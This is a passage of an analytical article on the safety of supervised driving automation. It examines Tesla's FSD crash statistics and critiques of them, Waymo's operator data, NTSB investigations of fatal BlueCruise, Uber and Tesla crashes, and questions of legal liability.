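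Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That fits the evidence on these cars. But the newest Nissans in the studies are from 2019 and the newest BMWs from 2017, and current systems may be better. The older systems also could have prevented only a small share of crashes. Cicchino calculates that only 6 per cent of American police-reported crashes in 2021 were of kinds relevant to these systems and happened on interstate highways. A system that also drives on city streets could affect many more crashes.

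### What Tesla claims

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, stops at traffic lights, turns at junctions and changes lanes by itself while the driver supervises. Tesla's cars transmit data to the company, so it knows whether FSD was on before a crash. The lack of this information was the biggest weakness of the Nissan and BMW studies.

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) reports Tesla's American figures as of July 2026. Teslas using FSD had one major collision every 5.5 million miles, while manually driven Teslas with modern safety features had one every 2.2 million miles. Minor collisions happened every 1.6 million miles with FSD and every 717,000 miles with manual driving.

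Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dossier for European regulators, defines a major collision as one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint goes off. A minor collision sets off no such restraint but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it.

### Comparison with the average American car

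Tesla's executives made a much bigger claim in 2025, when they said that FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. The company's website later put the figure at seven. In May 2026 Reuters published an investigation of these statistics, which Carrier Management (2026) reprinted in full. Eleven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's methods for Reuters, and ten called the results misleading marketing.

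Tesla's largest error was to compare its own crashes that set off an airbag with a national estimate of all crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow. Many crashes that require a tow don't set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the comparison with only airbag crashes in both groups, the tenfold advantage fell to about threefold.

In a note on its methods, Tesla says it chose the database on towed vehicles because, of the three federal crash databases it considered, that one's crashes were closest in severity to Tesla's own major collisions. That is a reasonable way to choose a database, but Reuters points out that the same database records which crashes set off airbags, so Tesla could have used only those crashes.

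Benedetti does not think the corrected figure shows that FSD is three times safer, because the comparison has other flaws. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, which means many of the other vehicles lack automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring. According to Tesla's own records, its oldest cars, which lack such features, had more than twice as many major collisions per mile in 2025 as newer Teslas when people drove both by hand.

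The same correction would reduce FSD's currently claimed advantage over the average American vehicle from seven times to about 2.3 times, which is close to its advantage over Teslas driven by hand. If both figures are roughly right, Teslas driven by hand set off their airbags about as often as the average vehicle on the road, which is nearly nine years older. This inference is rough, partly because the national mileage includes lorries and motorcycles, but it fits Koopman's observation that Teslas have unimpressive insurance records for injuries.

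One possible explanation is that Tesla owners are worse drivers than average. Another is that they leave the easy miles to FSD and drive the hard ones themselves. Dividing the miles this way would also distort the comparison between Teslas using FSD and Teslas driven by hand.

### Teslas with FSD and Teslas driven by hand

Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one. Its European dossier reports that comparison by road type for North American driving from January to October 2025.

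| Type of road | Miles with FSD | Major collisions with FSD | Per million miles with FSD | Per million miles by hand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeways | 1,206 million | 142 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% lower |
| Arterial roads | 201 million | 29 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector roads | 423 million | 162 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% lower |
| Local access roads | 82 million | 49 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% lower |
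| All roads | 1,912 million | 382 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 61% lower |

The overall reduction of 61 per cent overstates the difference between FSD and manual driving, because 63 per cent of FSD miles were on freeways, compared with 46 per cent of manual miles, and freeways have far fewer crashes per mile. At the manual collision rate for each type of road, the FSD miles would have produced about 753 major collisions. There were 382, which is 49 per cent fewer.

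Cicchino cites a similar analysis by Goodall, who adjusted the crash rates of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, for the amount of freeway driving. Goodall also found a smaller gap between automated and manual driving than Tesla had reported.

The fleet comparison avoids several of Reuters' objections. Both groups consist of Teslas with modern safety features, and the same equipment records collisions in both, so the comparison isn't affected by the age of the average American car or by the difference between counting airbag deployments and counting towed cars. Koopman objects that a very violent crash can destroy the transmitter before it sends any data, and he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. Missing crashes would make both crash rates too low, but they wouldn't favour FSD unless they were more common with FSD on.

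The cars in the two groups still differ somewhat. The FSD group includes only Teslas with Hardware 4, a recent version of the on-board computer. Tesla does not limit the manual group this way, so that group also includes older cars.

#### Crashes after the driver takes over

Koopman and Reuters also criticise the five-second rule. American regulators require companies to report crashes that happen within 30 seconds of a Level 2 system being in use. Suppose FSD steers towards a kerb, the driver grabs the wheel, and the car spins into a tree eight seconds later. Tesla would count that as a manual crash, so the rule makes FSD look better and manual driving look worse.

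This probably isn't the main reason for the difference. Tesla's rule would have to leave out about 370 major collisions, nearly as many as it counted, to bring FSD up to the manual rate. Most crashes that follow directly from an automation failure should happen within a few seconds. The drivers on Volvo's test track had only about three seconds between seeing the obstacle reappear and reaching it.

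#### Easier miles and different drivers

A harder problem is that drivers choose when to use FSD. If someone switches it off in a snowstorm and crashes ten minutes later, the crash is counted as a manual driving crash. Koopman notes reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare, and glare also makes driving more dangerous for people. Reuters cites research showing that motorists often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic.

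Tesla concedes in its dossier that its fleet figures do not adjust for weather, time of day, traffic or the difficulty of the situation. It says readers should treat them as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". This describes the data fairly and is far more cautious than the company's public claim that the benefit is "undeniable".

For these choices to explain the whole difference, manual miles would have to be about twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same type of road. That is a large gap, but the Nissan study shows that one nearly as large can have causes other than the system. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 43 per cent fewer rear-end crashes on slow roads, where drivers would hardly have used it, compared with Tesla's figure of 49 per cent. People who pay for FSD may also be older, richer or more careful than other Tesla owners, as Koopman suggests.

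Tesla could reduce this doubt by asking volunteers to leave FSD off on random days, as participants in the AAA Foundation's study did, and comparing their crashes on those days with their crashes on days when FSD was available. It could also check whether cars using FSD have fewer crashes that FSD can hardly affect, such as being hit from behind while waiting at a red light.

#### Changes from 2024 to 2025

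Tesla's figures also offer some evidence on whether a better car might crash more because its drivers stop watching. On urban collector roads, major collisions with FSD fell by 43 per cent per mile between 2024 and 2025, and Tesla says drivers also took over less often. On freeways, the collision rate rose by 17 per cent, but that could easily be chance. In the city, the software seems to have improved enough to outweigh any decline in supervision. However, the mileage with FSD grew about 4.5-fold over the same period, so the drivers and the journeys may have changed as well.

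### Twelve collisions in Europe

The Netherlands approved FSD in April 2026, and Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania soon followed. Reuters reported on 1 September that Tesla claimed 4.1 times fewer collisions with FSD than with manual driving in those five countries, over more than 100 million kilometres. Cars using FSD had three collisions on motorways and nine on other roads. Manually driven Teslas had 137 on motorways and 490 on other roads, according to *特斯拉FSD欧洲碰撞率低4.1倍 欧盟审批有望提振销量* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网.

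With only 12 collisions, the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.3 to 8 times. Chance alone can't explain the difference, but its size is uncertain. A month earlier, Tesla had put the advantage at 5.2 times, when it had recorded six collisions on ordinary roads and no major ones on motorways.

The Belgian figures are more striking but less reliable. Matta's *150 vs. 1* reports that Teslas using FSD had one collision off the motorway in 9.5 million kilometres between mid-June and the end of August. Manually driven Teslas had 150 in 146.9 million kilometres, a rate nearly ten times as high. One more FSD collision would have halved that ratio. The difference was much smaller on motorways.

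The European figures have the same problem of drivers choosing when to use FSD. The first owners to try it may also supervise it unusually closely, as two of the three groups in the Volvo trial seemed to do at first. The records cover at most about five months of use in each country.

Tesla's dossier also reports that, in tests, its own engineers drove more than 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without any collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". Ordinary owners driving by hand in North America would have averaged fewer than one major collision over that distance, so the result is weak evidence about serious crashes.

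European regulators have examined some of this evidence. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours. According to Tesla, RDW also spent several months helping audit the North American collision data, including whether Tesla had correctly recorded who or what was driving. This partly answers Koopman's complaint that nobody outside the company can check its figures. Even if an audit confirms Tesla's counts, it doesn't show how many crashes FSD prevented.

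*Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that European authorities refused to release the safety data behind the approval. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that researchers consider some of the figures Tesla presented in Sweden and the Netherlands misleading. Outsiders could not see the breakdown by road type until Tesla published its safety dashboard in September.

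### How much the driver contributes

Tesla's figures do not measure how safe FSD is by itself, because a supervised crash rate also depends on how many of the car's failures the driver catches. Even if every objection to the figures turned out to be wrong, they would show only that FSD with a driver is safer than a driver alone.

In its dossier for regulators, Tesla attributes the low collision rates partly to "the driver's ability to take over control" and to the monitoring that keeps drivers attentive. It argues that judging FSD only by how well it carries out manoeuvres would mischaracterise the system. Anyone who uses the same collision rates to show that the driver is unnecessary is ignoring Tesla's own explanation of them.

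Reuters also reported accounts from two former Tesla employees who labelled video from the company's cars to train its software. They described clips in which FSD failed to recognise pedestrians on a crossing and the driver took over at the last second. Reuters did not see the clips, and labellers see only the footage managers assign to them, which may include an unusual number of failures. The accounts show that drivers sometimes prevent serious crashes, but they cannot be used to estimate how often.

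While Waymo still relied on trained operators, it tried to measure how many collisions they prevented. Its 2020 report, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covered about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with an operator at the wheel. When an operator took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the operator had left the car alone. The cars had 18 actual collisions, counting even light contact, and the simulations produced 29 more.

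On these figures, the cars would have had 47 collisions without their operators, or 7.7 per million miles. The operators prevented 62 per cent of these and missed 38 per cent. The miss rate probably overstates the operators' failures, since nobody in the Waymo could have avoided some of the 18 collisions that happened. Waymo also built the simulations itself, and they had to assume how other drivers would have reacted.

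Even so, the simulations provide evidence that a supervised crash record lacks. They suggest that Waymo's cars were already fairly good in 2019 and that their operators still made them considerably safer. Tesla has recordings of drivers taking over from FSD, so it could run similar simulations. The results would show whether FSD is more like a good car that is poorly supervised or a bad one that relies on good supervisors to prevent crashes.

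### Tesla's robotaxis with safety monitors

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. At first an employee who could intervene sat in the front passenger seat of every car, and other employees watched remotely. In May 2026 Reuters reported that the service had only about 50 cars and that some still carried human monitors.

In *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, Gioino (2026) counts 14 crashes by mid-January 2026 in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla says that the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would be about 3.5 in 800,000 miles. Gioino concludes that the robotaxis are four times worse than people.

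This comparison has the opposite flaw to Tesla's, because it sets a broad count of crashes against a narrow one. In two of the five most recent crashes, the car reversed into something at 1 or 2 mph. In another it collided with a lorry at 4 mph, and in a fourth a stationary Tesla and a bus collided. Most of these probably didn't change the car's speed enough to count as minor collisions under Tesla's definition. In the fifth, which was more serious, the car drove straight into a fixed object at 17 mph.

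A fairer benchmark is Goodall's estimate that human drivers have 20 crashes per million miles, including the slightest bumps. At that rate, they would have 16 crashes in 800,000 miles, close to the robotaxis' 14. But Goodall may have counted some bumps too small for Tesla to report, because federal reporting rules narrowed in June 2025. The 800,000 miles is also uncertain, because it is extrapolated from a figure of about 700,000 paid miles through November. If that figure leaves out driving between passengers, the robotaxis' true crash rate is lower.

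The early robotaxi record therefore doesn't show that the cars are four times worse than people, but it also gives no sign that they are much safer, even with monitors on board. Waymo's cars, with nobody in the driver's seat, did far better than human drivers in the IIHS study.

### Gaps in American crash reports

Through December 2025, Tesla accounted for 2,439 of the federal crash reports on Level 2 systems, about 85 per cent of the total. These reports may not be a good way to compare Tesla with other makers of supervised cars.

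That share doesn't show that Teslas are more dangerous than other supervised cars, because Tesla learns of many crashes automatically. A company whose cars don't transmit crash data may hear about a crash only if the driver complains or the police get in touch, and they may not know whether the automation was on. A company with few reports may therefore have safe cars or incomplete crash data.

The reports also lack the figures needed to calculate a crash rate. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out in a letter to NHTSA that companies need not disclose how many such cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel (published in June by the Office of Senator Markey, 2026). A company with ten times as many crashes as a rival could have a lower crash rate if its cars traveled twenty times as far.

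NHTSA describes the reports as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies. A few similar crashes may be enough to reveal a fault, so the reports can serve this purpose without mileage figures. But they omit near misses, which are the best evidence of what supervisors prevent. If a driver brakes just in time for a child the car has not detected, the company does not have to report it. The senators want NHTSA to collect data on mileage, road types and some incidents short of a crash, such as sudden stops and traffic violations. Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) reports that the agency was reviewing the letter and that Tesla did not comment.

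Even when a company reports a crash, the public may not learn what happened. The senators say Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds the details of its crashes as confidential business information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla had redacted the explanation of why the cars were stationary.

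## Investigations of individual crashes

Some cars with partial automation record where the driver is looking, so investigators can sometimes trace a failure of supervision glance by glance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had such records from two American crashes in early 2024 that together killed three people. In both, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

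Both drivers were using BlueCruise in its hands-free mode, which works only on certain motorways. A camera on the steering column checks where the driver is looking.

### San Antonio: one second on the road

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in the middle lane. Its driver had about four times the legal level of alcohol in his blood, though the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, where the limit was 70, and killed the Honda's driver.

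The road was straight and lit, and the Ford driver had a clear view of the Honda's position for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." A woman in a Chevrolet ahead of him, who was controlling her speed manually, had changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda. She saw the crash in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later, by her estimates.

The Ford's camera recorded where the driver looked in his last five seconds.

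| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

He looked at the road for one second in total. When his last glance began, the Honda was about seven metres away.

The monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout those five seconds. It issues an alert when a driver looks away for five continuous seconds, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds resets the timer. A driver could therefore alternate between looking away for 4.8 seconds and glancing up for 0.2 for a whole journey, watching the road for 4 per cent of the time, without an alert. The European rating standard that NTSB cites requires a two-second look to reset the count of repeated glances.

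He had already received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after at least five seconds of looking away. He looked up after each one but then looked away again, so he spent at least 14 of the last 34 seconds not looking at the road.

Hazards are also easier to miss when they are rare. In an experiment that the NTSB cites, people watching brief clips missed 57 per cent of sudden, obvious hazards when only one clip in 100 showed a hazard. A driver on a nearly empty motorway has little reason to expect a parked car.

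The car did not slow down, partly because Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Its sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking for a bridge could cause a crash behind the car. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. The emergency braking system was on but did not activate the brakes, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to respond at that speed at night.

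The driver was therefore the main protection against hitting a stopped car. The manual told him to keep his eyes on the road at all times, but it didn't specifically tell him that he had this role. He had bought the car new, it had covered nearly 12,000 miles, and NTSB concluded that he understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do.

### Philadelphia: facing forward with a phone

Eight days later, at 3.16 a.m., a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A woman in a Hyundai Genesis swerved round them, lost control and hit the barriers. Then a 23-year-old woman in a Ford with BlueCruise on hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, in roadworks where the limit was 45 mph. Both men who had stopped were killed. One was standing beside the Elantra and the other was getting out of it.

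The monitoring system recorded that the Ford driver was looking ahead for all of the last five seconds before the crash, and it recorded high confidence that she was attentive. But a photograph from its camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position, with a phone, in the same model of car. When he looked at the phone, the system recorded that he was looking at the road.

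The NTSB concluded that she was probably using her phone. It could not examine the phone, and the records show no call or text at the time of the crash, so any use would have been for something else.

She had also been drinking. NTSB estimated from a hospital test about three and a half hours later that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the legal limit of 0.08. A later test found cannabis, though its effect on her is uncertain. The monitoring system, which Ford built to detect distraction, was not designed to detect drunkenness.

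Her speed left her less time to react. Because of the road's curve and crest, drivers could first see the Elantra from about 160 metres away, a distance a car covers in five seconds at 71 mph but almost eight at 45 mph. The Genesis may have hidden the Elantra for part of that time. The Ford stored only two seconds of the relevant data from before the crash, so the NTSB could not tell when the Genesis moved out of the way.

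The car had a feature that keeps its cruising speed near the posted limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. Even with the feature on, they could set the speed up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB has asked Ford to allow less speeding and to stop drivers from turning off emergency braking while they use BlueCruise.

The argument that people crash too has some merit here. In 2023, 12,429 people in the United States died in crashes involving a drunk driver, and this driver might have crashed if she had been steering by hand at the same speed. But the car would also have hit the Elantra with nobody supervising it, so her failure to prevent the crash is no reason to let that car drive alone.

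Better automatic braking would not depend on the driver's attention. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to avoid a stationary vehicle automatically at speeds of up to 62 mph, and at least to start braking at speeds of up to 90 mph. The NTSB estimated that if the Ford in the San Antonio crash had begun braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. The chance of a serious or fatal injury would have fallen from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

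### Williston, Mountain View and Tempe

NTSB had already investigated several deaths in cars with supervised automation. The first was in Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when a lorry turned across the path of a Tesla on Autopilot. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph without braking. NHTSA estimated that the Tesla driver should have been able to see the lorry for at least seven seconds before the crash. In the 37 minutes that Autopilot had been on, the steering-wheel sensor had detected the driver's hands for only 25 seconds. NTSB also blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way.

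In Mountain View, California, in March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla out of its lane towards the end of a concrete barrier between the motorway and an exit, and sped up. The driver was playing a game on his phone and did not react, although he had told his family that the car had steered towards the same barrier on earlier journeys.

Five days earlier, a test car belonging to Uber had killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The person at the wheel was a paid safety operator. NTSB's investigation found that the car had failed in several steps:

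1. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a crossing.
2. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.
3. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms.
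4. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's software was driving, so the operator was the only protection against a mistake like this one. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. She looked up about a second before the impact and braked after it.

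Uber had trained this operator, banned phone use and put a camera in the car, but the operator did no better than the distracted owners. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and its managers rarely looked at the recordings.

| Crash | Speed at impact | What the automation did | What is known about the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | 74 mph | Failed to brake for a crossing lorry | Hands rarely detected on the wheel |
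| Tempe, 2018 | 39 mph | Failed to predict a pedestrian's path | Paid operator, streaming a show on a phone |
| Mountain View, 2018 | 71 mph | Steered towards a barrier and sped up | Playing a phone game |
| San Antonio, 2024 | 75 mph | Failed to brake for a stationary car | Mostly looking at the car's screen |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | 72 mph | Failed to brake for a stationary car | Drunk and probably using a phone |

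In all five cases, the car did not warn the supervisor in time to respond, and the supervisor did not brake before the impact. Most of the cars' failures resulted from known design limits or deliberate design choices rather than broken parts. Ford and Uber had both limited automatic braking to avoid false alarms, and relied on a person to brake when the car did not.

Different measures might have prevented each failure. A stricter glance timer might have helped in San Antonio, but it would have done little in Philadelphia unless the camera could also recognise a phone. In Tempe, managers could have watched their own recordings. Keeping hands on the wheel might have helped in Mountain View, because that was the only one of the five crashes in which the car steered into danger.

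NTSB notes that it found driver inattention or distraction caused by overreliance on the automation in each of its earlier Level 2 investigations. In some, investigators inferred inattention from the driver's failure to respond to an obvious hazard. Such a failure does not prove inattention, because some drivers on Volvo's test track hit an obstacle they were looking at. Nobody knows where the Williston driver was looking, and he may have seen the lorry and waited for the car to brake.

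### Katy, where the driver pressed the accelerator

A supervisor can also cause a crash. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 with FSD on was approaching a T-junction at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas. It went straight through the junction at more than 70 mph, in a 30 mph zone, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila inside.

The driver told police that the self-driving software (FSD) was on, according to Fortune (2026). It was, but the car's data indicated that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). These findings are preliminary, and NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

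The crash gives some support to Musk's argument that a human supervisor can make a car less safe. A passenger in a driverless taxi could not have floored the accelerator. But Musk was mainly worried about people interfering when the car would have driven better without them, and investigators have not explained why this driver pressed the pedal. People also press the wrong pedal in ordinary cars, so he might have had the same crash without automation.

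This crash shows how easy it would be to miscount crashes that supervisors cause. Under Tesla's five-second rule, it would probably count as an FSD collision, and a database that records only whether the automation was on would not distinguish the Katy crash from the San Antonio crash. A single case can't show how often supervisors cause crashes, which is the rate *c* in the earlier formula.

### The failures that nobody investigates

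Nobody can calculate the miss rate, *m*, from investigators' files, because the files leave out the dangerous failures that supervisors catch. If the San Antonio driver had looked up two seconds earlier and swerved, the NTSB would have had no crash to investigate. Even a supervisor who caught 99 of every 100 dangerous failures would appear in the files only for the one they missed.

The files also cover only a small selection of the crashes. Tesla has reported thousands of crashes. Since 2016, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver assistance was in use, and about two dozen people died in those crashes, according to Emirates 24|7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*.

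Some failures of supervision also go unrecorded. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB, a month after it happened. The police and the NTSB could not have established that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help, and reading the monitoring data required a special tool from a supplier. Elsewhere, police have probably recorded similar crashes as ordinary rear-end collisions.

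Ford's cars may already hold some of the missing evidence about crashes that drivers prevented. When BlueCruise is on, the monitoring system saves a record of where the driver had been looking if the airbags go off, the emergency braking engages or the driver brakes suddenly, so it should capture some near misses. If Ford collected these records from many cars, researchers could compare drivers who reacted in time with those who didn't. They would still have to judge which sudden stops had prevented a crash, as Waymo did with its simulations.

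### When the cameras cannot see

FSD uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. NHTSA is investigating whether Teslas detect when glare, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view and warn the driver. Tesla added software in 2021 that is meant to do this.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either gave no alert about its cameras until immediately before the crash or did not recognise the conditions at all. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

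Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have caused the company to under-report such crashes for part of the period.

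On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall request. In June, Emirates 24|7 reported that the analysis covered 3.2 million Teslas. NHTSA can close an engineering analysis without a recall, and the upgrade is not a finding that the cars have a defect.

Failures caused by poor visibility should be among the easier ones to supervise, because the driver can usually see the fog or glare too. An attentive driver could slow down or take over without waiting for an alert. But a driver who relies on alerts may assume that no alert means the system can still detect what is ahead. Glare also makes it harder for people to see, so some of these drivers might have crashed without automation. Without mileage data for comparable conditions, nobody can tell from nine crashes whether FSD made them more likely.

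### Blacked-out reports

Outsiders know much less about several recent deaths than about the BlueCruise crashes. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that Tesla had told regulators its driver assistance was on when one of its cars crossed a central reservation and killed a man. Tesla had redacted details of the crash. A month later, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described more deaths whose federal records were redacted.

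The two fatal crashes of Teslas that had stopped in live lanes happened at night in October 2025, one in Florida and the other in Arizona. Other vehicles hit the cars, both 2020 Model 3s. Popa reports that for both crashes Tesla also withheld the software version and whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for.

A company may have a fair reason to keep competitors from learning how its software works, but withholding a basic account of the crash is harder to justify. Without that account, outsiders can't tell whether the car made a mistake, the driver overrode it as in Katy, or another road user was at fault. The redactions can also hurt Tesla, because readers who see only that the automation was on may blame the automation for a crash that the driver caused.

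### Who is held responsible

Prosecutors in the Tempe case concluded in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Prosecutors later charged the operator at the wheel with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber reached a civil settlement with members of Herzberg's family.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the system and the company behind it. Control is spread among designers, managers, software and the operator, but the public and the courts tend to look for one responsible person and to blame the operator, who is closest to the accident, even if he or she had little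 control over what happened.

In the 2018 Tempe crash, Uber, not the operator, had chosen to delay the automated system's emergency braking by one second, disable Volvo's automatic emergency braking and remove the second crew member. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors.

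The usual reply to Elish's argument is that supervisors accept the duty to watch the road. Uber paid its operator to do this, but she was looking at a phone. The San Antonio driver had instructions in his manual to keep his eyes on the road, and he received an alert to do so eight seconds before the crash. If supervisors could blame the machine whenever they looked away, they would have less reason to pay attention. The reply seems right about people who choose to use a phone, and they had more control than Elish's argument suggests.

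The reply is weaker when the driver is trying to supervise. Volvo's experiment showed that agreeing to supervise does not make a person good at it. A company that knows how often people fail at supervising is better able to prevent the harm than a driver who doesn't know.

A court can hold both the driver and the manufacturer responsible for a crash. In Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. In August 2025, jurors in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensatory damages of $42.6 million and punitive damages of $200 million.

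Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* notes that McGee had already settled with the victims. Tesla argued that it should not pay for what a distracted driver did, and pointed out that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Although a driver who bent down to find a phone in an ordinary car might well have crashed too, the jury decided that the way Tesla designed and released Autopilot had helped make McGee inattentive. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

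Tesla has appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which had not ruled by July 2026. In a brief filed that month, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups argued that the verdict would create a duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. Their concern is legitimate, because manufacturers need to know in advance what the law requires. But if the law required only features that are already standard, a whole industry could avoid liability by leaving out the same safeguard.

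Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also sided with Tesla and want the court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. If the court does neither, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Based on the figures above, that limit would be about $128 million, and it would not change Tesla's share of the responsibility.

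The Katy case may test the same question on facts that favour Tesla more. ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) reports the driver's arrest. Avila's daughter and son-in-law have sued the driver and Tesla, according to ABC13 Houston's *Crash victim's family files lawsuit against Tesla, driver* (2026). They sued before the NTSB published its finding about the accelerator.

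Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat of a car approved to drive itself will generally not be liable to prosecution for how the car drives while the automation is in control. A company will be responsible instead. The Act does not give this protection to a driver supervising a Level 2 car.
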